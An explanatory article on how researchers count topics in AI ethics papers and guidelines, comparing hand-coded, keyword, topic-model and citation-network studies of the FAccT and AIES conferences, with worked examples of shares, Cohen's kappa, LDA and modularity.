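# What AI ethics research studies: counts of topics in papers and guidelines

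## What do studies of AI ethics topics count?

AI ethics is the study of the moral and social problems that artificial intelligence raises. The field's two main conferences began in 2018, and governments, companies and civil groups have issued hundreds of documents setting out ethical principles for AI. Researchers have since begun to measure both the field's papers and these documents. They collect them, sort them by topic and report shares, such as the percentage of papers that deal with fairness. A study that measures a body of literature by counting its papers, topics, citations or authors is called a bibliometric study. The documents it counts are its corpus, and the size of the corpus is the denominator of every share.

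### The conferences and the guidelines

Conferences matter more in computer science than in most disciplines because computer scientists consider peer-reviewed proceedings as rigorous as journals. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. (The ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists.) It grew out of a workshop on fairness in machine learning that was then more than four years old. The first conference had 17 peer-reviewed papers and over 450 attendees, according to its press release. One of its two best-paper prizes went to a study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in classification, and the other went to Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues for a study of risk prediction at a child-maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania.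 The conference was called FAT* until the organisers changed the name straight after the 2020 meeting. FAccT's statement of purpose cites software that helps decide who gets credit, insurance, parole or social security. The programme chairs accepted 325 of 985 papers for the 2026 conference.

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) opened three weeks earlier, on 1 February 2018, in New Orleans. The ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) founded it. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017), a notice from the ACM's special interest group on AI, said that the spread of AI was raising concern about value alignment (getting AI systems to act on intended values), biased data, regulation and lost jobs, and that only an effort across many disciplines could address it. The notice invited papers on fairness and transparency, but also on "human-level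 AI" and "controlling AI", subjects that FAccT's press release left out. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists sponsors including IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers and two organisations that work on catastrophic risks, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, though a sponsor list is weak evidence of what a programme contains.

AIES accepted 61 papers in 2018, its first year, and 238 in 2025, according to a table in its *Program Guide* (2025). The welcome letter containing the table gives 57 for 2018, so a topic's share of that year's papers could be calculated from either total.

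Both conferences now invite work on alignment, but they differ on hypothetical work. For 2026, FAccT listed "value alignment and human feedback" among its topics but put work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" out of scope. AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) invites papers on value alignment, moral decision making and the control of AI systems. It especially encourages work on real deployments but doesn't exclude hypothetical work. A paper about machines far more capable than today's would therefore probably be easier to get into AIES than into FAccT.

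A guideline is a document, usually not legally binding, that states principles for developing or using AI. The ethics guidelines that a European Union expert group published in 2019 are a well-known example. No conference collects guidelines into yearly proceedings, so anyone counting them must first search for them, and two searches can return different sets.

### Which papers are in

A researcher can build a corpus of papers by searching a database for keywords or by taking every paper from chosen conferences. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses the second method, with about 80,800 papers from five large conferences. It explains that AI terms now occur in so many disciplines that a keyword search would include many peripheral papers.

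A topic's share of papers depends on which conferences a study includes, and the effect can be large. The corpus of *Whose Safety?* (2026) holds 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, but only about 1,700 of them (2.5%) come from ethics conferences. If 170 of those ethics papers dealt with a question that no other paper addressed, that question would account for about 10% of the ethics conference papers but about 0.25% of the whole corpus.

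*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses a narrower corpus of 942 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES, from 2018 to July 2025. It compares these 1,775 papers with 1,780 on AI safety, which is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. The safety papers came from an existing collection and a manual search of laboratories and authors, so the similar totals are not evidence that the two fields are the same size.

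### Four ways of counting

In **hand coding**, people read each document and give it labels from a written list, called a codebook. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) downloaded all 224 papers in the FAccT proceedings for 2018 to 2021, including 186 full-length articles and 38 extended abstracts. They started with three topics (fairness, accountability and transparency) and added long-term impact after trying the list on a fifth of the papers. Two of them coded the full texts. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 papers from FAccT and AIES over the same years, reading each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion.

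Human readers can tell what a paper is about even when its vocabulary is unusual, but they can only record topics that the codebook has a label for, and labels can mislead. For example, "long-term impact" in the codebook of Laufer and colleagues covers topics such as feedback loops, polarisation and disinformation, not the distant future of AI. A newer method uses a language model to read the papers, as *Bridging the Gap* does with full texts.

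A **keyword search** counts a paper if it contains at least one term from a list. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) applies this rule to ethics terms at security and privacy conferences. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it also counts papers that mention a term without studying it. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the FAccT and AIES proceedings from 2018 onwards for the word "trustworthiness" and got 241 papers. After removing six extended abstracts and screening the rest, they kept 43, so a keyword search alone would have given a count more than five times as large. Not all of the 198 excluded papers used the word only in passing, because the team also deliberately left out papers that discussed trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it.

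A **topic model** is a statistical method that, without a codebook, groups words that tend to occur together and describes each paper as a mixture of the groups. A researcher then names each group based on its words. Laufer and colleagues set the number of groups to 22 for the FAccT papers. They left one group, which consisted of words like "may", "should" and "possibly", out of their chart.

The fourth way is to map **networks**. A citation network links papers to the papers they cite, and a co-authorship network links researchers who have written papers together. An algorithm can look for clusters with many links inside and few to the outside, which often correspond to research areas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses networks of authors and their research, drawn from 102,329 conference papers, to measure how connected the safety and ethics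 communities are.

### From one paper to a percentage

In an invented example, researchers study a program that a hospital uses to pick patients for extra care. They find that the program overlooks poor patients more often than rich ones, and they propose that hospitals commission and publish a yearly audit. FAccT accepts their paper in 2020.

Suppose a team wants to count the topics of papers at FAccT from 2018 to 2021, and its corpus (also invented) contains 200 papers. The hospital paper is included because it appeared at FAccT in those years. The team would have missed it if it had been published in a medical journal instead.

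Two coders label the topics of a paper. Both choose fairness, because the paper compares groups of patients, and accountability, because it proposes an audit. One coder also chooses transparency, because hospitals would publish the results. They check the codebook, which reserves transparency for papers on how people can inspect or understand a system, and drop that label.

Suppose that 119 of the other 199 papers carry the fairness label and 49 carry the accountability label. Adding the hospital paper makes the totals 120 out of 200 (60%) for fairness and 50 out of 200 (25%) for accountability. If the coders had kept the transparency label for this paper, that topic's share would have been half a percentage point higher. Small errors like this distort counts of rare topics most, because one extra paper increases a count of 50 by only 2% but a count of two by half.

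The other methods would record the same paper differently. A search for "justice" would miss it if it uses the word "equity" instead. A topic model might classify it as half health care, a third fairness and the rest law. A citation network could place it among medical papers if it mostly cites those.

The hospital paper counts once in the total number of papers but under two topics, so shares can add up to more than 100%. Laufer and colleagues put 69% of the FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 under fairness, 26% each under transparency and accountability, 17% under long-term impact and 31% under other topics. These shares add up to 169%, so the average paper fell under about 1.7 of the five headings.

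FAccT's programme chairs used the opposite rule for 2026 and listed each accepted paper under one primary focus area:

| Primary focus area, FAccT 2026 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

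Each paper gets only one label, so the counts add up to 325 papers (the shares add up to 99% because of rounding). The hospital paper would be counted under either evaluation or policy, and its other subject would be left out of the table. The two sets of figures can't be compared to find a trend, even for topics with similar names, because a topic's share can fall simply because each paper is limited to one label.

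### How far two coders agree

If labels depended on who happened to read the paper, the shares would mean little. The usual check is to have two people code the same papers independently and compare. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who tick boxes at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

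A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Say that two coders each decide whether 100 papers are about fairness:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 90 papers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder says yes half the time. By chance alone, they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the papers and both say no to another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. This example has as many yeses as noes. When hardly any papers carry a label, chance agreement is very high and kappa is harder to interpret.

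Birhane and colleagues had two independent annotators for 91% of their papers and report very high kappas, between 0.91 and 0.93. In Mehrotra and colleagues' trustworthiness review, three researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers and averaged only 0.62, which rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion and recoding. By then they had worked out a common reading together, so 0.62 is probably the better guide to how well a new team would agree on the same papers. Kappa also doesn't measure whether a label's name fits what it covers. Two coders can agree perfectly on what "long-term impact" covers while their readers take it to mean something else.

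### The ultimate-value question

Most of the work described so far takes systems that exist, or soon will, and asks whether they treat people well. A different question is which values or goals should finally guide a highly capable AI, and whose they should be. Call this the ultimate-value question. To count papers on it, a coder needs a test:

- A paper meets the test if it argues about which values a highly capable AI should finally serve, or about whose values those should be.
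- A paper does not meet it if it only fits a model to given preferences, measures bias in a present system or proposes oversight.

Two hypothetical papers would meet the test. One argues that a superhuman AI should promote the welfare of every creature able to suffer, even where people would choose otherwise, so it takes a side on which values the AI should follow. The other argues that such an AI should weigh the wishes of all living people equally and give no priority to the company that built it, so it takes a side on whose values count.

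The prize-winning study of the child-maltreatment hotline does not qualify because it examines the fairness of a tool that a county already uses. A less obvious example is a paper that describes training a language model to give the answers that paid raters prefer and shows that the model does so better than earlier ones. This is AI alignment, research on making AI systems act on intended goals or values, and the paper may well use the word "values" often. But it takes the raters' preferences as given and does not examine whether they are the right ones to serve.

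A paper might propose letting a randomly chosen panel of citizens write the rules for a commercial chatbot. Such a paper does address whose values should count, but it concerns a present product and rules that the company could rewrite next year. A strict coder would exclude it for that reason, while a lenient coder would include it because whoever writes the rules for today's chatbots is setting the pattern for their successors. I see no way to settle the matter from the wording of the test.

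 A careful count therefore gives its figure both with and without such papers.

Titles are a poor guide to a paper's topic. In 2025, AIES held a session called "Alignment with Whom? AI, Lay Judgment, and Expertise". A paper on whether doctors or laypeople should label medical training data would fit that title without addressing the ultimate-value question the title seems to raise.

### Why people want these counts

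Much of this counting is done by researchers criticising their own field. Laufer and colleagues, who are affiliated with FAccT, started from complaints within that community that a few narrow topics, such as mathematical definitions of fairness, were crowding out AI governance. A count lets others check such complaints. Birhane and colleagues asked whether papers deal with the people whom AI systems harm, and concluded that the treatment of marginalised groups "remained shallow".

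Both teams came to the papers with views of their own. Laufer and colleagues state that they began by believing FAccT would benefit from a wider range of issues, politics and research methods. Birhane and colleagues argue for ethics grounded in concrete cases, and they give "threats from super-intelligence" as an example of the hypothetical questions to which abstract ethics can lead. Such views influence which labels a codebook contains, and therefore which shares anyone can report, but they do not make the numbers wrong.

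Another reason to count topics is to guide funding. Birhane and colleagues point out that the field shapes policy and, directly or indirectly, funding and research agendas. A funder can use a table of each topic's share of papers to see which topics have many papers and which may be neglected, much as Laufer and colleagues set out to find "major gaps" in FAccT's work. Such a table can show whether the ultimate-value question is neglected only if the codebook has a label that would catch papers on it and the conferences in the corpus are willing to publish them.

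## What do FAccT and AIES papers study when people classify them by hand?

Laufer and colleagues made the most complete hand count of FAccT's topics, covering 2018 to 2021, and found that more than two thirds of the papers dealt with fairness. In two later reviews that include FAccT and AIES papers, governance and transparency were the most common topics. Each team collected different papers and drew up its own labels, so these results don't contradict each other.

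### Four years of FAccT papers

Benjamin Laufer and Hoda Heidari, two of the study's five authors, coded the papers. For each one, they recorded a short synopsis, the research design, the academic field, the topics, the area of application (such as lending or policing) and any well-known dataset it used. They took the subtopics of fairness, accountability and transparency from FAccT's earlier calls for papers. They gave each paper every label that fitted it.

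| Topic, FAccT 2018–2021 | Share | Papers (approx.) | What the codebook puts under it | Most common subtopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | 155 | Fairness between groups, individuals and subgroups; causal approaches; trade-offs; interventions; types of bias; dividing resources | Discrimination between groups |
| Transparency | 26% | 58 | Transparency; explainability; interpretability | Explainability |
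| Accountability | 26% | 58 | Rights and due process; policy and regulation; professional codes and industry standards; oversight, auditing and liability; models from marginalised perspectives | Professional codes and standards |
| Long-term impact | 17% | 38 | Strategic behaviour; sequential decisions; feedback loops; polarisation; trust and disinformation | Trust and disinformation |
| Other | 31% | 69 | Privacy and surveillance; human factors; other desiderata | Not stated |

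Most of the fairness papers looked at whether outcomes differ between social groups. A typical question would be whether a lender's model rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Few studied procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made, for example whether an applicant can see and dispute the evidence.

Fairness has eight subtopic labels and transparency has three, so coders had more ways to file a paper under fairness, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 43 percentage points. Fairness and machine learning also ranked highest in the topic model and citation map the team made from the same conference's papers.

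Laufer and colleagues labelled 61.3% of the papers as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), 29.7% as humanities, social sciences and arts, 11.3% as philosophy and 9.9% as law.

The figures on datasets are easier to misread. Three public datasets came up most often:

- Adult Income, which researchers use to predict who earns above a certain amount, in 18.7% of cases.
- COMPAS, which holds risk scores for criminal defendants in the United States, in 17.3%.
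- German Credit, which sorts borrowers into good and bad risks, in 10.7%.

These are shares of the 75 papers that used an off-the-shelf dataset, so they represent 14, 13 and 8 papers. Together the three datasets appear in at most 35 papers, which is nearly half of the 75 but less than a sixth of the whole corpus. Papers that tested methods on ready-made data did therefore rely on a few old datasets, but most FAccT papers used no such data. Another 23 papers used original data.

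### Accountability without much regulation

Most of the roughly 58 accountability papers were about self-governance, meaning that they proposed technical tools for auditing or standards for industry to adopt. They contained little about regulation or how anyone would enforce compliance.

The codebook had a label for policy and regulatory frameworks, so the coders could have recorded such papers if there had been many. But the neighbouring label combines auditing with compliance and liability, so it would cover both a company that audits its own hiring software and a court that makes the company pay damages. Readers can't distinguish self-governance from outside control using that label alone, and have to rely on the coders' overall description of the papers.

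The gap may reflect where and when the research was published. Legal scholars often publish in law reviews, which a count of conference papers leaves out. All 224 items also appeared before the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when there was much less AI regulation to write about. These explanations don't make the finding wrong for FAccT, but they are reasons not to extend it to research on AI regulation in general or to FAccT today.

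### Did the two coders agree?

Laufer and colleagues report no kappa or other measure of agreement for this coding. They also don't say whether both coders read every paper or divided the papers between them, so readers can't tell how many labels would change if two other people did the work.

Fairness would still be the most common topic by a wide margin if a second team moved 20 papers into or out of each topic. Its share could fall from 69% to about 60%, while accountability's could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%. The order of the other topics is much less certain, and the tie between transparency and accountability doesn't show that researchers gave the two exactly equal attention.

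### What "long-term impact" covers

The codebook calls its fourth topic "Long-term/social impact", though "social impact" describes it better. Strategic behaviour means changing what you do to get a better result from a system, as when a borrower opens an extra account because a credit-scoring model rewards it. Sequential decisions are decisions that affect later ones. For example, a refused loan can damage the record the next lender relies on. In a feedback loop, a system's output affects the data it later receives. Police record more crime where a program sends them to patrol, so the program sends them back. The last two subtopics are polarisation and trust or disinformation, which are familiar problems on social media.

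All five can arise with ordinary software already in use. None of the labels covers AI systems far more capable than today's, or the values such systems should serve, so the 17% doesn't measure interest in advanced AI.

The hypothetical paper on a superhuman AI and the welfare of all creatures able to suffer would have fitted none of the four named topics well. The coders would probably have put it under "other desiderata" and given its field as philosophy. The published share for "other" combines that label with privacy and human factors, so a reader can't tell whether there were no such papers or several. The 25 or so papers coded as philosophy would be a sensible place to look, but the field label doesn't show what they argue.

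After trying the codebook on a fifth of the papers, the team added a label for long-term impact but none for advanced AI. This is weak evidence that advanced AI was not a common topic, since the team would probably have noticed if many of those papers had been about it. But the trial could easily have missed a rare topic. If four of the 224 papers had dealt with advanced AI, a random fifth of the corpus would have contained none of them about 40% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

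### What members said was missing

Laufer and colleagues also asked the FAccT community which topics and values it wanted. They emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers from 2018 to 2021, and 60 (6.5%) replied. The sample was not random because people chose whether to answer, and even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Three quarters of the respondents reported expertise in STEM, and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts (some reported both). Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The five authors all describe themselves as liberal or left-wing, and say their team also lacks a broad range of political views.

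One survey question was whether FAccT research should soon address moral or social values beyond fairness, accountability and transparency. Thirty-six people answered, about 4% of those invited. The published summary groups their answers into 19 values, including care, dignity, participation, privacy, safety, solidarity and sustainability. Respondents also asked for room for non-Western values and for ways to balance conflicting interests, such as those of companies and governments. These two requests relate to whose values should count, but the summary doesn't connect them with highly capable AI.

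Respondents gave philosophy, history and culture comparatively low scores for intellectual merit, impact and priority at future conferences. This could mean that they thought little of philosophical work or, as the authors suggest, that they think philosophers have better places to publish. One respondent complained of a lack of integration between FAccT and philosophers, and blamed the technical nature of FAccT's research. If philosophers who write about the ultimate-value question publish elsewhere, a count of FAccT papers will miss their work even with a good codebook.

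The mailing list had the same limit, since it did not include people whose papers FAccT had rejected or people who had never submitted one because they thought their subject didn't belong there. These people might well have named different gaps. The survey is a useful source of complaints and ideas, but it can't show how common any of them was.

### A review that puts governance first

Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) found a different order in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*. They reviewed 164 papers from four conferences: 30 from AIES, 32 from FAccT, 68 from CHI and 34 from CSCW. CHI and CSCW are older conferences on how people use computers and work together through them.

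The team searched the four conferences' proceedings in May 2023 for papers containing "human-centered AI", "ethical AI" or "responsible AI", with "AI" abbreviated or written out. The search found 190 full papers, and two authors excluded 26 that used a phrase only in passing or were off topic. The same two divided up the remaining papers, noted each one's contributions in the paper's own words, and discussed 27 doubtful cases. They built their themes from these notes, without a preset list of topics. Like Laufer and Heidari, they report no agreement figure.

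The review also covers 28 patents, which the team found by running the same search at the US patent office and sorted into the same six themes:

| Theme | Research papers (of 164) | Patents (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 94 (57%) | 6 (21%) |
| Fairness | 71 (43%) | 11 (39%) |
| Explainability | 41 (25%) | 13 (46%) |
| Human flourishing | 23 (14%) | 4 (14%) |
| Privacy | 19 (12%) | 4 (14%) |
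| Security | 10 (6%) | 2 (7%) |

Papers could carry several themes here too, and the average was about 1.6.

Governance comes first among the papers partly because of how the team collected them. Papers on how a company applies its ethical guidelines very likely use the phrase "responsible AI", since firms such as Google, Microsoft and IBM use it themselves, but a paper that proves a theorem about a fairness measure has no need for it. The search thus probably favoured papers on guidelines and company practice over technical work on fairness. It also reached only a small part of FAccT. It found 32 FAccT papers, equal to about 8% of the 416 from 2018 to 2022 in the corpus of *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), a study of how Western the conference's research is. Nearly two thirds of the 164 papers came from CHI and CSCW, which Laufer and Heidari did not cover.

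The choice of documents can change which topics rank highest. Governance ranks first among the papers but third among patents found with the same search terms and sorted into the same six themes, while explainability moves from third to first. Tahaei and colleagues expected governance to lead in research, because conferences publish theory, reviews and debate while patents are closer to products. Each of the 28 patents accounts for 3.6 percentage points, so the exact shares mean little, but the drop in governance from 57% to 21% is too large for one or two doubtful labels to explain.

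The shares also depend on how topics are labelled. Under governance, Tahaei and colleagues include guidelines for how AI should work, laws, tools for auditing, documentation of data and models, people's right to contest a decision, and the influence of company money on research. Much of this would come under accountability or transparency in Laufer and Heidari's codebook. Each of those two labels applies to 26% of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021, so the share with at least one could be anywhere from 26%, if the labels always appear together, to 52%, if they never do. The top of that range is not far from 57%, but the published shares aren't enough to work out the exact figure.

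The invented 2020 paper on the hospital program that overlooks poor patients would fall under fairness and accountability in Laufer and Heidari's classification. Tahaei and colleagues would have included it in their corpus only if it contained "responsible AI" or one of the other phrases. They would then have counted it under fairness, and also under governance because it proposes an audit.

### Too little governance or too much?

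The two studies' recommendations appear to conflict. Laufer and colleagues call for more work on governance and accountability, while Tahaei and colleagues want researchers to look beyond governance and fairness, which may not prepare the field for AI's unforeseen effects.

Both findings can be right, because they use "governance" differently. Laufer and colleagues found a lack of work on regulation and its enforcement, but plenty on audit tools and voluntary standards, which the later review counts as governance. A funder who read only the two headline findings might cut support for research on AI law because "governance" already had 57% of the papers, but that figure doesn't show how many of them were about law.

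The 23 papers under "human flourishing" are about the well-being of people whom current systems affect, such as content moderators who see disturbing material, badly paid workers who label data, safety drivers in self-driving cars and children whose data companies keep. This label, too, is easy to misread, because it sounds like an answer to what an advanced AI should aim for. Tahaei and colleagues place one of the papers closest to alignment under governance instead. It offers a mathematical model of how much an intelligent agent must learn to behave morally with almost no error. From that description, the paper is about how an agent can learn a morality, not which morality it should learn, so it would not meet the test for the ultimate-value question. Its classification suggests that a paper which did meet the test could also have been placed under governance, where it would not be visible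 in the totals.

The team acknowledges that researchers' interests affect the themes they draw from papers. After finishing the review, they gave all 164 abstracts to ChatGPT and asked it for themes. ChatGPT produced ethical implications of AI, practical applications of AI, understanding and documenting data, and user engagement. None of these four exactly matches any of the team's six themes, and the team judged them too general to be of much use. The comparison is uneven because ChatGPT had only the abstracts and the team had the papers, but it does show that the same papers can yield very different lists of topics.

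### What papers on trustworthiness are about

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed only FAccT and AIES papers. Their review runs to September 2025 but does not include that year's AIES papers. Of the 43 papers that passed their screening, 31 came from FAccT and 12 from AIES.

The team recorded which values AI systems should have according to each paper. Transparency was the most common, in 26 papers (60%), followed by fairness in 19 (44%), accountability in 12 (28%), privacy in eight, and security and human oversight in five each. The team also compared the papers with the dimensions of trustworthiness in a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Transparency was again the most common, in 21 papers, while controllability appeared in five and safety in three.

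The subject of the review largely explains this order. People who ask whether a system deserves trust naturally ask whether they can see how it works. In a set of papers on discrimination, fairness would have come first. For the same reason, the three papers on safety show only that few authors counted safety as part of trustworthiness, not how much FAccT and AIES publish about safety. Mehrotra and colleagues find the low number surprising because both the EU's AI Act and the main technical standards treat safety as a key component of trustworthiness.

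Two of the 43 papers in this later corpus examine AI policies and standards, and one of those analyses what the EU's AI Act requires of explanations. The review also lists "conformity with regulations & guidelines and ethical considerations" as a motive for about half the papers. That label combines law with ethics, so we can't tell from it whether the gap in work on regulation has since closed.

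The review also found weaknesses in the papers' methods. It counted 34 of the 43 papers (79%) that did not explicitly check, either by formal verification or under realistic conditions, whether their measures or claims held up. The discussion section instead gives the figure as "nearly half" of the papers, but 34 is the safer figure because it comes from the detailed results.

The review uses "values" to mean desirable properties of a product. It distinguishes the values that designers intend, the values that the design contains, and the values that people actually get from using the system. In 32 papers, the intended values did not carry over directly into the values people got. One example is an experiment on automated loan decisions. It was meant to let people judge whether such decisions are fair, but it measured how well explanations worked for participants in a controlled setting, who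 may have needed much less from an explanation than someone whose loan a bank has refused.

None of this addresses what a highly capable AI should ultimately aim for. The closest the review comes is its criticism that researchers rarely examine who decides what counts as trustworthy. That question is about whose values count, but it concerns products such as hiring tools and medical software. The corpus is also a poor place to look for work on ultimate values, because the team excluded papers that discussed trustworthiness only in theory. About two thirds of the studies it kept are empirical.

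### Hand counts since 2021

A short search found no hand-coded count of topics for the full FAccT or AIES proceedings of 2022 to 2026. The 224 items that Laufer and Heidari read are less than a fifth of the papers FAccT has accepted since 2018. These reviews cover AIES even less. Tahaei and colleagues coded 30 of its more than 800 papers, and Mehrotra and colleagues coded 12. Birhane and colleagues read a large set of AIES papers from 2018 to 2021, but mainly to see how they dealt with harm to marginalised groups.

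Several newer hand counts each cover a single topic. For *AI auditing* (2024), researchers went through the 2018 to 2022 proceedings of FAccT, AIES and five other conferences and found 237 audit studies. This confirms that auditing is a substantial line of work, but FAccT's and AIES's shares can't be calculated from the combined total for all seven conferences. For *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), reviewers manually screened 727 papers from four sources, including FAccT, kept 189 on bias, and labelled them in January 2025. Both counts show something about how researchers approach one subject, but not whether that subject has grown or shrunk relative to others, since the reviewers set aside everything else.

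*A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) shows how hard it can be to label even a single topic. Two authors coded 202 papers by how they dealt with equity. Some papers fitted none of their four categories, so they labelled these "equity discussed briefly". Forcing these papers into the nearest category would have raised the four shares and hidden how little they discussed equity. The team explains that it calculated no agreement figure for its open-ended coding because it aimed to find themes through discussion. That is a reasonable way to explore a literature, but readers can't judge how reliable the themes are.

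Two sources cover all or nearly all of the recent proceedings, but they can't extend the series from 2021. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* uses a language model instead of human readers to analyze full texts, and the FAccT chairs' table for 2026 covers a single year and allows only one label per paper.

To measure change since 2021, a team would have to apply Laufer and Heidari's labels and overlap rule to later papers. It would also have to recode some of the earlier papers to check that it reads the labels as Laufer and Heidari did. The team could add a label for the values of advanced AI to the existing codebook, but to measure a trend in that topic, it would have to review all 224 earlier papers.

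## Do automated methods find the same topics?

Automated methods and the hand count both show that fairness was FAccT's main topic from 2018 to 2021. Their results match less closely on the smaller topics, and studies of whole databases rank topics differently because they also include journals on medicine and education. None of the automated methods reliably detects a subject that only a few papers discuss.

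### How a topic model sorts words

Laufer and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a common kind of topic model in which each topic is a list of words with a probability for each word. The team worked in five steps:

1. They took the 186 full-length FAccT papers and left out the extended abstracts, many of which described tutorials or performances.
2. They removed tables of results, mathematical symbols and very common words, and cut the papers into chunks of 200 words. This gave 7,149 chunks, or about 38 per paper.
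3. A program counted the words in each chunk and ignored their order. The vocabulary came to 23,764 words.
4. The team chose the number of topics, called k. They trained models with 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 topics, looked at the results, and kept the model with 22.
5. After the program had sorted the words into topics, the team gave each topic a name. They called one "policing", for example, because its words included "crime", "allocation" and "police".

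To sort the words, the program first gives every word in every chunk a random topic. It then goes through the words one by one and draws a new topic for each, using this rule:

chance of topic t for word w ∝ (other words in the chunk with topic t + α) × (share of topic t's words that are w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is a small constant that keeps the chance above zero. Suppose a chunk has nine words besides "cost", six in topic A and three in topic B. "Cost" makes up 2% of the words in topic A and 8% of those in topic B. Ignoring α, the products are 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 and 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, so the program is twice as likely to put "cost" in topic B as in topic A. After many rounds, words that often occur in the same chunks tend to end up in the same topic.

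Four of the 22 topics concerned fairness. One combined words like "fair" with "optimal" and "cost", and another combined them with "parity", "protected" and "sensitive". A hand coder would put all of these papers under fairness, so the model gives more detail than hand coding does on subjects with many papers.

The model also shows changes over time, which the hand-coded shares don't because they combine all four years. Accountability became more common each year. Legal, social-science and ethical writing grew so much in 2021 that it became one of the most common topics of the whole period. The team's yearly chart compares each topic only with its own four-year average, so it shows that accountability rose but not by how many papers.

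### Why a rare subject rarely gets its own topic

A subject discussed in one FAccT paper in a hundred would appear in about two of the 186 papers, or about 77 of the 7,149 chunks. With 22 topics, the average topic covers about 325 chunks, as much text as eight or nine papers, so a topic for those two papers would be less than a quarter of the average size. The model usually fits the whole corpus better by splitting a large subject, such as fairness, into one more topic instead.

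The words of the two papers then go to other topics. For example, the hypothetical paper arguing that a superhuman AI should promote the welfare of every creature able to suffer would add a little text to three topics, and nobody reading the results could tell that it was there. "Welfare" and "utility" are typical words of a topic on the welfare of social groups, "moral" of one of the fairness topics, and "rights" of the topic on law.

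A rare subject is more likely to get its own topic if its vocabulary is distinctive or if k, the number of topics, is larger. With 100 topics, the average topic would cover about 71 chunks, close to the number in the two papers. But many of those topics would be fragments of larger ones, and people would have to read and name all 100.

### Finding groups in a citation network

Laufer and colleagues also built a network of FAccT papers, the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. They then looked for clusters in it, which they call communities. The usual measure of how well a network divides into communities is called modularity:

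Q = (1/2m) × Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m]

The sum runs over all pairs of papers i and j in the same community. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two papers have a link and 0 if they don't, kᵢ is the number of links paper i has, and m is the total number of links in the network. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the number of links expected between the two papers by chance. For each community, the sum equals the share of all links inside it minus the square of its share of all link ends.

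For example, take five papers. B cites A, C cites both A and B, D cites C, and E cites D. There are five links and therefore ten link ends. The table compares three ways of dividing the papers:

| Division | First community | Second community | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, E | 3/5 − (7/10)² = 0.11 | 1/5 − (3/10)² = 0.11 | 0.22 |
| A, B and C, D, E | 1/5 − (4/10)² = 0.04 | 2/5 − (6/10)² = 0.04 | 0.08 |
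| All five together | 5/5 − (10/10)² = 0 | | 0 |

The first division is the best because it cuts only the link between C and D. A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so the team used the Louvain algorithm, which moves papers between communities and merges communities for as long as this raises Q. Their version also accounts for the direction of each citation. A citation from a widely cited paper to an obscure one counts as stronger evidence of a shared subject than the reverse, because it is less likely to happen by chance.

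Modularity can also hide small groups. In a network with 10,000 links, two small groups of papers with 100 link ends each would have an average of 100 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.5 links between them by chance. A single citation between the groups exceeds that, so merging them raises Q even if they cover different topics.

### How the communities compare with the hand count

The team named the communities after reading the titles of their papers. These were the ten largest, shown here with an approximate match to the topics in the hand-coding:

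| Community | Frequent words in titles | Closest hand-coded topic |
|---|---|---|
| Social science, ethics and accountability | ethics, social, accountability | Accountability |
| Fairness and machine learning | fair, learning, machine | Fairness |
| Explainability | explanation, learning, model | Transparency |
| Bias in word embeddings (numbers that represent a word's meaning) | bias, embeddings, word | Fairness |
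| Bias in vision | learning, bias, recognition | Fairness |
| Privacy and security | privacy, data, learning | Other |
| Recommender systems | recommender, collaborative, diversity | No clear match |
| Sponsored search and news media | search, bias, online | Fairness |
| Racial disparities | race, ethnicity, disparity | Fairness |
| Strategic responses | strategic, signaling, social | Long-term impact |

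Five of the ten communities match fairness, which hand coders found in 69% of the papers. Accountability, transparency and long-term impact have one community each. The five fairness communities don't represent 50% of the papers, because communities differ in size and include many papers that never appeared at FAccT. For example, the most-cited paper in the recommender community dates from 2009, nine years before the first FAccT conference.

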